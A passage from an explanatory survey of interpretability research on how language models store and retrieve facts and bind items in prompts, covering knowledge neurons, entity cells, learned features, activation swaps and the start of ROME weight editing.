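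For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score. It then compared differently worded prompts for the same fact and kept only the neurons that most of them shared, to filter out neurons that respond to wording or grammar. For each relation, it adjusted the share of prompts required until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The final average of 4.13 is therefore partly a result of these settings and doesn't show that BERT needs only about four neurons for a fact.

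Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. For comparison, zeroing neurons chosen by their activity level lowered the probability by 1.5%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.3%.

These percentages are relative, so a 29% fall lowers a probability from 0.50 to about 0.36. The comparison favors the knowledge neurons because the attribution score estimates the effect of zero ablation, while activity doesn't. It still shows that a strongly active neuron can have little influence on the answer.

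Two other results depend less on how the team chose the neurons. Pairs of facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while pairs with different relations shared 0.09. On text from the web, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 for passages containing both the subject and the answer, 0.019 for passages selected only for containing the subject, and −0.018 for random prompts, so the neurons respond to something more specific than the subject's name.

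The neurons shared by two facts about capitals may represent the relation between a country and its capital rather than either fact. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for such neurons and found that switching off more of them damaged more facts. Facts varied widely in how many of these neurons could be switched off before the model failed to recall them, and some neurons served several relations. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact has its own small set of neurons.

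### The same method finds neurons for grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the attribution method to search BERT for neurons that express grammatical number, which is not a fact about the world. They used 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. In "Carl cures those horses", for example, the plural noun requires "those" instead of "that".

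They found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The plural neuron was selected for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less probable and most singular words more probable. By the measures Dai and colleagues had used, grammatical number was about as localized as many facts, and its neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts.

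But the intervention rarely changed which word the model preferred. The largest drop across the four reported sets of sentences was from 100% to 94.8% in how often BERT chose the correct form. Niu and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons gave the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the data.

Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together more than it tracks a rule of grammar. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" and that these patterns are not knowledge.

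Much of the original finding still holds after Niu and colleagues' results. Changing a few neurons does shift the probabilities of related words much more than those of unrelated ones, and they accept that the neurons hold concentrated information. BERT learned both its grammar and its facts in training, so finding neurons for one doesn't show that the weights lack the other. But the results weaken the inference that the few neurons this method finds are where the model keeps the fact, because the method finds a few neurons for almost anything and the model's final choice usually doesn't change without them.

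Whether a pattern of word associations counts as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined. Niu and colleagues expect knowledge to carry over to synonyms and to the reverse statement, so a model credited with knowing that Ottawa is Canada's capital should also be able to name the country whose capital is Ottawa. A model can store information in its weights, and so have parametric memory, without meeting that standard.

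### A single neuron for a person or a city

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain contains "grandmother cells", single neurons that respond to one person or thing. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for the equivalent in language models. They kept the entity the same across prompts and varied the attribute mentioned, with phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", whereas Dai and colleagues had varied the wording of one fact.

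They recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Because typical values differ widely between neurons, they first standardized each value z against 399 general prompts. They then ranked neurons by a stability score:

*stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)*

A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. Neurons that respond strongly and consistently therefore score higher. The top-scoring neuron is the candidate "entity cell". The researchers note that the ranking can be unstable because they used only two prompts per entity.

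In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top-ranked neuron was in layers 0–5 for 99% of the 200 well-known entities tested. This fits the account in which early MLP layers build up information about the subject, although the ranking alone shows only a correlation.

#### Suppressing the cell

The suppression test multiplies a neuron's value by a negative number. When the researchers multiplied the value of Obama's candidate, neuron 10941 in layer 2, by −3, the model's recall score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The score is based on log-probabilities and uses the model's results for unfamiliar names as a reference point, so 0.123 doesn't mean that the correct answers kept 12.3% of their probability. In tests of this kind, suppressing 131 of the 200 cells damaged recall of the matching entity without disrupting the model in general.

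Yona and colleagues describe this as evidence that the neuron is necessary for recall. But the intervention reverses the neuron's contribution instead of removing it, so recall might survive removal. The near-perfect score for Trump does rule out general damage in that case.

#### Activating the cell without the name

For the injection test, the researchers replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the vector at X to the average over many entities and then changed the cell to

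*average value + α × (value for the entity − average value)*

With α = 1, the cell has the value it normally has for Obama. The test succeeds if the first token of a correct answer is among the model's five most likely next tokens.

The 131 neurons that had passed the suppression test had 262 associated questions. The model passed the same test on only 109 of these questions when the prompt contained the real name, so the researchers ran the comparison on those 109. Injecting the matching neuron succeeded on 63.3% of them. Using the average vector alone succeeded on 1.8%, as did injecting a different entity's neuron. Injecting the five top-ranked neurons together instead of one increased the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42 out of 79.

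Excluding questions that the intact model gets wrong is reasonable, since they can't be used to test whether recall has returned. But the 63.3% rate then applies only to a selected group. It corresponds to 69 questions, or 26% of the 262 questions about entities that had already passed one test.

The strength of the intervention, α, is a more serious problem. For each entity, the researchers tried nine values of α between 1 and 200 and reported the best, which they acknowledge may make the results too optimistic. At α = 200, the cell's departure from the average is 200 times its normal size. Tuning alone probably doesn't explain the result, because nine attempts that each succeed 1.8% of the time would yield at least one success at most about 16% of the time. But the result doesn't show that the cell is sufficient at values that occur in ordinary text, and a test at one fixed strength would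 be more informative.

Even when an injection succeeds, the neuron's role is closer to identifying Obama as the subject of the question than to storing his spouse's name. The average vector already indicates that X is some entity, the question supplies the relation, and the later layers still have to retrieve the answer. The neuron gives access to facts that other parts of the model store.

#### Does the cell respond to the entity or to its name?

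Most misspellings and alternative phrasings for Obama led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons represent the entity rather than a particular string of letters.

Their full list of cells contains some exceptions, in which two entities share a neuron: Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the last token of the name, so some cells may respond mainly to a word and its associations. The neuron for Madrid and Atlético de Madrid passed the suppression test for both, so passing doesn't guarantee that a cell is specific to one entity.

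#### Other models

Further training Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the top neurons were again in early layers, but changing them had weaker effects. In four models from other developers, far fewer cells passed. The injection results below use a different criterion from the 63.3% figure above. The correct answer must reach at least 30% of its normal probability and clearly beat the controls.

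| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed injection | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

Injection worked about as well in OLMo as in Qwen2.5 for cells that had passed the suppression test, but suppressing a cell in OLMo also harmed recall of the control entity. The top neurons in these four models were spread over more layers and tended to be deeper.

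A method that picks one neuron per entity can't show how a model represents an entity with many neurons. The numbers for Llama and Mistral may be low because those models spread identity across more neurons, or because the ranking picks the wrong ones. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may also contribute. For now, the claim that a single neuron can control recall is well supported for many famous entities in one model, but only weakly supported elsewhere.

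### Learned features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, so a neuron is often an awkward unit to switch. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units by writing an activation x as

*x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + e*

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is that feature's strength on this input, b is a constant vector and e is the part the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training makes e small and keeps most of the strengths at zero. A transcoder has a similar structure but takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so its features describe what the layer computes. To switch a feature off, a researcher subtracts f × d from the activation.

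Learned features may not be a large improvement on neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that people can interpret a model's own MLP units nearly as well as learned features.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to study how Gemma 2 models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Across films, cities, songs and athletes, they found some features that were active on entities the model knew facts about and others on entities it didn't. Strengthening an "unknown entity" feature made the chat version decline questions about entities it knew, and strengthening a "known entity" feature made it invent answers about entities it didn't know. These features therefore affect whether the model tries to recall a fact, but they don't supply the fact.

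### Swapping the middle step of a two-step question

Some questions require using one fact to find another. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model may first retrieve Texas and then Austin, or it may have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin. A correct answer alone doesn't show which method the model used.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate fact when it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used transcoder features to trace how the model reached "Austin" and found a group of features representing Texas. When they suppressed these and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The later step evidently takes the state as an input and finds its capital, so the model does use the intermediate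 fact. The trace also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which operates alongside the route through Texas.

#### What the features leave out

The leftover term e limits what such experiments can show. Suppose a researcher switches off every known Texas feature and the model still answers "Austin". The model may have used the shortcut, or e may still contain information about Texas that no feature captured. The unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the intermediate step was unnecessary.

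The leftover e can matter even when it is small. If the features account for 90% of an activation's variance, the missing 10% could still include the direction that determines which of two states the model is in. One check is to delete e. If the model's output changes, the features alone don't fully describe the computation.

Tracing also follows causes through a substitute model built from features, so a path that runs partly through the error term e will look weaker than it is or be missing. Swapping the Texas features for California features in the original model partly avoids this problem. It shows that these features can change the real model's answer, but not that the trace found every route.

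### A shared workspace for intermediate facts

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, repeated the two-step test on a larger scale with a different kind of direction. They estimated how a small change in the residual stream at a given layer alters the model's final vectors, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. Combining the average with the matrix that turns final vectors into word scores gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. The "spider" direction, for example, is a change in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of slopes it averages.

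One experiment used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers used the lens to find it in the middle layers. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained and swapped the two amounts. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would then have 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". They left the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

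On 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate for a random alternative of the same type made the matching answer the model's first choice in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate ("spider" for "ant") took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"), which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number. If the "ant" direction changed the answer without a second step, because it already contained some of the answer "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

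#### How much lies outside the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues also measured what these directions leave out. For each intermediate concept in 90 questions, they built a second representation by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split this representation into a part made of up to 25 word directions, which typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the word-direction part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder.

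The remainder might work by causing later layers to write the concept back into the word directions. When the researchers held those directions at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of its effect on these questions passes through the word directions. This kind of test is a better way to judge an incomplete description than the share of variance the description explains, because it measures the effect of the missing part.

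Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of directions that seemed to feed many different computations, so they compare it to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a limited store that many processes in the brain can read. They tested this by making the same swap in prompts with different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. Of 192 such tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and numbers worst, perhaps because the model doesn't calculate with the direction for a number word.

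#### When information is present but unused

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in one language and swapped that language's direction for another's. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, although the model used it in only some of them. So finding a concept with the lens, like finding it with a probe, doesn't prove that the model uses it.

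The team tested the workspace as a whole by removing the ten strongest word directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The most extensive version reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to near zero. Accuracy was almost unchanged on multiple-choice questions and on tasks that ask the model to find an answer in a given passage. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

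The effect on recall of single facts is less clear. Gurnee and colleagues describe one-step factual recall as largely independent of the workspace. But the same ablation lowered Sonnet 4.5's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Many trivia questions describe their subject indirectly, so the model must identify the subject before it can recall the answer, which may explain part of the drop. Producing an answer may also depend more on these directions than choosing one from a list does.

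The lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 0–5 of 28, within that range. The workspace experiments therefore examine what a model does with an entity or fact after retrieving it, and they provide little evidence about how the early layers recognize a name.

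## Exchanging activations to find how facts in the prompt are retrieved

A model can't look up a fact in its weights if the fact appears only in the prompt. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", it can answer "Who loves pie?" only if its activations record which person goes with which food, not just which people and foods the prompt mentions. The problem of representing these pairings is called the binding problem.

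### Making the same swap in a hypothesis and in the network

The main tool for studying binding is the interchange intervention, which is activation patching between two intact prompts. The researcher copies one activation from the run on a counterfactual prompt into the run on the original. These experiments test what the copied activation represents, so each hypothesis has to predict a specific answer that the model will give after the patch. The factual recall experiments instead measured how much patching restored a known answer.

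Causal abstraction supplies those predictions. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model with a few variables and rules. One hypothesis about binding has two rules:

- position = the number of the pair that contains the queried food
- answer = the person in the pair with that number

For "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", the position is 2 and the answer is "Ann". For the counterfactual prompt "Tim loves ale, Joe loves tea. Who loves ale?", the position is 1 and the answer is "Tim". If the researcher copies the value 1 into the causal model for the original prompt, the model's answer changes to "Pete", the first person in that prompt.

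The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network. If the copied activation carries the position, the network should output "Pete". If it already carries the answer, the output should be "Tim", and if it carries nothing relevant, "Ann". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the network and the causal model give the same output. A high score supports the hypothesis only to the extent that rival hypotheses predict different outputs, so the counterfactual prompts need to be chosen to distinguish between them.

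### Labels that link the members of a pair

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that a model gives each pair of related items in a prompt, such as a person and a country, its own label, or binding ID, and adds it to the vectors of both items. To answer a question about one item, the model finds the other vector with the same label. The experiments mainly used a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. A typical prompt states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city one of them lives in.

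In one test, researchers changed the signals that encode each token's position so that the two names moved past each other. The model's answers barely changed, so the label isn't simply the token's position. It does follow the order of the pairs, with one label for the first pair and another for the second.

They then estimated the difference between the two labels by subtracting the activations of first countries from those of second countries and averaging the results over 500 samples, so that differences between particular countries canceled out. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should exchange their labels, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok.

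The model did so almost every time. Measured against the original pairing, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. Exchanging the labels of the names instead had the same effect. When the researchers exchanged both, the labels matched again and accuracy returned to at least 0.97. Accuracy also stayed at or above 0.97 in every test with random vectors of the same length, so the effect depends on the direction of the change and not its size.

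The labels also carry over between tasks to some extent. Feng and Steinhardt erased them from prompts with three pairs, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33), and then added estimated labels. Labels estimated on the same task raised accuracy to 0.88, those from a task about colored shapes to 0.71, and those from a task about biographies only to 0.47. They also found a question-answering task in which the model binds items in another way.

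### Passing on a position

Binding IDs describe what the vectors contain, but not which components use them. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced those components in LLaMA-7B in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with a query such as "Box F contains the". They replaced the activations passing along one connection between attention heads at a time, using values from prompts about random boxes and objects, and kept the heads whose connections affected the answer most.

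This left 72 heads in four groups, which work in sequence:

1. At the earlier mention of "F", heads collect information about that part of the list.
2. At the "F" in the query, heads fetch this information.
3. Other heads carry it to the final token.
4. A last group uses it to attend to "apple", and copies that word to the output.

When the researchers set all other heads to their average values, the model still answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as when it was intact. It scored zero when they kept only a random set of heads of the same size, while guessing among the seven boxes would give 14%. Further swaps, which varied one property at a time, showed that these heads pass along the queried box's position in the list, rather than the name of the box or the object.

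The same 72 heads also recovered at least 88% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of the model. This suggests that the mechanism survives further training, though all four models share an origin.

### Pointers, addresses and the answer "beer"

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) works out the positional account in more detail. In one of its stories, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. The experiments tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 80 stories whose questions it answered correctly.

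They describe retrieval as a "lookback". The model makes two copies of some reference information, here a marker for "first" or "second". One copy, the address, is stored in an earlier token's vector, along with content the model may use later (the payload). The other copy, the pointer, is carried to the token where the model will use that content. An attention head there matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to that token.

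The test of this account uses a question whose answer is "coffee", the second drink in the story. A counterfactual story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers replaced the vector at the final token with the one from the counterfactual story, one layer at a time. Swaps after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so the vector already contained the answer by then. Swaps between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", the first drink in the original story.

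"Beer" is the first drink in the original story, but it isn't the correct answer to either prompt. The model should answer "beer" if the swapped vector contains a pointer to the first drink but not yet the drink itself. General damage to the model is unlikely to produce this word so consistently.

Swapping vectors at a single location can miss a lookback. In another experiment, some stories state whether one character can see the other's actions. Swapping the vectors of that sentence affected the answer only in layers 10–23, and swapping the vectors of the question and answer tokens affected it only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were swapped together. Swapping at one location changes either the pointer or the address but not both, so they no longer match.

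These stories contain only two characters, so a position is either first or second. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a positional mechanism works on a long list.

### One swap that separates three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists. They point out that earlier support for the positional account came either from lists of two or three groups or, with seven, from experiments in which position alone predicted the model's behavior poorly. They compared three hypotheses about what reaches the final token before the model retrieves the answer:

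- **Positional:** the number of the group that contains the queried word.
- **Lexical:** the queried word itself, which the model uses to find that word's group.
- **Reflexive:** a pointer to the answer's own token.

Some questions need the reflexive mechanism because attention only runs backward. In "Ann loves pie", the model processes "Ann" before it reaches "pie", so the vector at "Ann" can't record what Ann loves. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves pie?" by searching for a name marked with "pie". But the vector at "pie" can contain a pointer to "Ann", which the model can retrieve when the question mentions "pie" and then follow back to the name.

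On an ordinary prompt, the three mechanisms give the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of prompts that make them disagree:

| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
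| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the vector at the final token of the counterfactual prompt into the run on the original prompt. If this vector carries the position, it points to group 2, and the model answers "jam" from group 2 of the original. If it carries the word "Ann", the model finds Ann in the original and answers "ale". If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model finds that word in group 3 and answers "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

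### What happens with twenty groups

The researchers ran two tasks on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion weights, but ran all ten tasks only on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence that the pattern holds across different tasks is therefore narrower than the totals of nine models and ten tasks suggest, though the pattern was consistent throughout.

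With 20 groups, the positional signal determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers from Gemma-2-2B. Many answers that matched none of the three predictions came from groups near the one the signal pointed to, so the signal is blurred rather than absent. People similarly recall the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle.

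The positional mechanism grew weaker in the middle of the list as lists got longer. Longer lists also make longer prompts, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler until all prompts had the same length. The results hardly changed, which means the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

In the middle of the list, the other two mechanisms compensated for imprecise information about position. With three items per group, the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, mainly on the lexical mechanism when it came last, and on both when it was the middle item.

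Blocking attention gave separate evidence that the reflexive and lexical mechanisms differ. The queried word appears once in the list and again in the question. For questions that depend on the reflexive mechanism, the researchers stopped the second mention from attending to the first mention and the token after it, and accuracy fell to 6%. In a test of the lexical mechanism, they stopped the second mention from attending to any item in the list, and accuracy stayed at 90%. The reflexive mechanism needs a pointer that has to come from the list, while the lexical mechanism uses the queried word, which is already in the question.

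### Pointer or answer?

The design leaves one confound, because the reflexive mechanism predicts "pie", which is also the answer to the counterfactual prompt. If the vector at the final token already contained the finished answer, the swap would produce "pie" without any pointer.

To tell these apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the counterfactual prompt with a word that isn't in the original, such as "cod". If the swapped vector holds the answer itself, the model should say "cod", but a pointer to "cod" should fail because the original prompt doesn't contain that word. They tested Gemma-2-2B with questions about the first item in each group, where the reflexive mechanism is strongest. When they swapped the vector at the last layer before retrieval, the model didn't give the new word.

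The researchers also swapped the vector one layer later, when the model has already retrieved the answer, to test whether the model simply avoids answers that are missing from the prompt. This time it gave the answer that was missing from the prompt. The earlier layer therefore contains a pointer, and the later one contains the answer.

### How well the combined account predicts the model

To measure how the mechanisms combine, the researchers wrote a formula that gives each group in the list a score. Let P, L and R be the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point:

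*score of group i = w × (bell curve centered on P, evaluated at i) + (lexical weight for L, if i = L) + (reflexive weight for R, if i = R)*

The formula then applies a softmax to the scores. The width of the bell curve depends on P, so the formula can represent a blurred position in the middle of the list. The researchers ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R, and averaged the network's probabilities within each combination. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages and tested it on held-out data.

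The often-quoted figure of 95% agreement comes from this test. It is a similarity between probability distributions (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence), where 1 means identical, and not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts. These are the scores for Gemma-2-2B on a task about musicians, by the place of the answer within its group:

| Version of the formula | First | Middle | Last |
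|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat "exact position only" as the prevailing view, but on average it does worse than giving every group the same probability. That comparison is harsh, because the exact version puts all its probability on one group and the measure heavily penalizes such certainty. Blurring the position raises the average from 0.44 to about 0.76, without either of the other mechanisms in the formula. Much of the improvement thus comes from correcting the positional account, and the rest requires the two new terms. These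 terms have the same separate roles in the table as they did in the swaps.

The pattern also held when the researchers varied the wording of the groups and when they put filler sentences between them. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal nearly vanished for every group in the first half of the list except the first. The researchers suggest this may explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts. But the filler contained nothing the model had to bind, so it was easier to ignore than most real text.

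### Learning which part of a vector to swap

These swaps replaced a whole vector, which can carry several kinds of information at once. To isolate one kind, researchers swap only a subspace, a set of directions within the vector. For a single direction v of length 1, the operation is

*new activation = original activation + (p′ − p) v*

Here p is the amount of v in the original activation and p′ is the amount in the counterfactual one. The part of the activation orthogonal to v stays the same.

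Researchers can find the direction v with distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. The search starts with a few arbitrary directions and swaps activations along them between the prompts in many pairs. It adjusts the directions to make the output predicted by the causal model more probable, but leaves the network's weights fixed. Researchers then test the subspace spanned by the learned directions on new pairs.

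*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) applies this method to prompts that give one object two values. For example, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, and the model must keep the two colors apart. In the paper's account, a "value slot" at the color word holds the color, and a "router" at the token that names the object selects which context the model reads from.

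In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping one learned direction made the model switch to the alternative color in 88% of new cases, and swapping four did so in all of them. But swapping one random direction did so in 58% of cases, as did swapping a direction computed from the average difference between the contexts, so only the improvement over 58% is evidence for the learned subspace.

The main test was whether a router learned for one kind of context works for others. The researchers trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind, such as hypothetical statements, and applied it unchanged to beliefs, fiction and the past. They scored the result as

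*transfer index = (other contexts − random subspace) / (trained context − random subspace)*

An index of 0 means the learned subspace does no better than a random one, and 1 means it works as well as it does in the context it was trained on. The averages were 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. All three averages meet this threshold, but in Qwen and Falcon the range over three runs extends below it. The results are stronger evidence for substantial sharing than for a single router.

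The evidence for a separate value slot comes partly from a companion paper on beliefs and partly from larger models. When a prompt stated both what Alice believes and what she used to believe, a subspace learned at the color word for one belief controlled the other at 0.90 of its full effect or more. Routers learned for the two beliefs had no effect on each other. This result seems to conflict with the claim of a shared router, as does a similar separation between belief and reality in the companion paper. Steele and colleagues consider the findings compatible. They think contexts that the prompt marks as different from the default, such as a painting or a belief, share a router that is separate from the default context's router. They leave open whether the routers of two marked contexts would separate in a direct comparison.

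They also tested whether a model uses the same information to report a color and to reason with it. The prompt gave a rule that assigns blue and green items to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping a subspace trained to change the reported color changed it every time but never changed the person. Swapping another subspace changed the person every time and the reported color in 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where swapping the color subspace changed the person in 49% of cases. A model can therefore use partly different directions to report a binding and to reason with it, so a swap that changes what the model reports may not change its reasoning.

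### A subspace that only appears to carry the information

A learned subspace can pass these tests even though the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens. The search may combine two unrelated directions:

- a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on any later component
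- a dormant direction, which could change the output but has the same value in both prompts

Suppose the counterfactual activation is (1, 0) and the original is (−1, 0), where the first number is the disconnected direction and the second the dormant one. Later layers read only the second number, so they can't distinguish these activations. Now swap along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The amounts of v are p′ = 1/√2 and p = −1/√2, so their difference is √2 and the new activation is

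*(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)*

The dormant value is now 1, although it was 0 in both prompts, and the output can change. Because the prompts differed in the disconnected direction, the swap activated a pathway that neither prompt had used.

MLP layers are especially vulnerable. In GPT-2, each has four times as many neurons as output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the directions in its neuron values have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search on a task about which of two names completes a sentence. They found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found another direction that encodes the same information and that the model does use, which they confirmed with further experiments on the mechanism. The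 method can therefore find directions the model uses, but a change in the output isn't enough to show that it has found one.

Alternatively, the layer in this example might really represent the information along two directions whose effects normally cancel. The swap would then reveal a hidden representation rather than creating a false one. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their analysis predicts such a subspace in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate. Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, replied in 2024 that the proposed definition of an illusion would also reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept.

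Part of this dispute is over whether a direction is illusory if the next matrix discards part of it. Finding a discarded part doesn't settle this, because a genuine direction in an MLP layer may have one too. A more informative check is to remove that part and repeat the swap. A genuine direction would still change the output. In the example above, only the dormant direction would remain, and the swap would do nothing because that direction has the same value in both prompts.

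The illusion is less of a concern for the binding experiments than for searches inside MLP layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues swapped in whole vectors that the model had computed on other prompts. Prakash and colleagues got the "beer" result both with whole vectors and with a subspace. Steele and colleagues relied on learned subspaces, but they worked in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions.

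### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for linear directions, but a network might represent a variable in a more complicated way. A researcher could allow for this by applying a nonlinear map to the activation, making the swap, and then reversing the map. Sutter and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom can make the test uninformative. As Steele and colleagues summarize the finding, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map has no limits.

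If every prompt produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. It assigns each activation whatever value the hypothesis requires, and after the swap it returns an activation that leads to the predicted answer. The interchange intervention accuracy could then be perfect even if the network never computed the variable.

Allowing only linear maps prevents most of this, but it assumes that the network stores its variables along directions. If the network doesn't, the search may fail even though the hypothesis is right. A high score is therefore stronger evidence when the map is simple and the subspace also works on cases not used to train it. Steele and colleagues defend their router on these grounds. They used linear subspaces, and one trained on statements about the past also worked on statements about the future in 81–90% of cases, compared with 27–33%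 for a random subspace.

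## Editing weights to test where facts are stored

Editing weights tests storage more directly than swapping activations does. If a layer stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, a small, well-chosen change to that layer's weights should alter the model's answers about the tower's location and little else.

### Deriving the rank-one edit

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing. It changes only W, the second matrix of one MLP layer. ROME treats the full list of neuron values at a token as a single key, k, and the layer's output, Wk, as the value for that key, rather than giving each neuron its own key.

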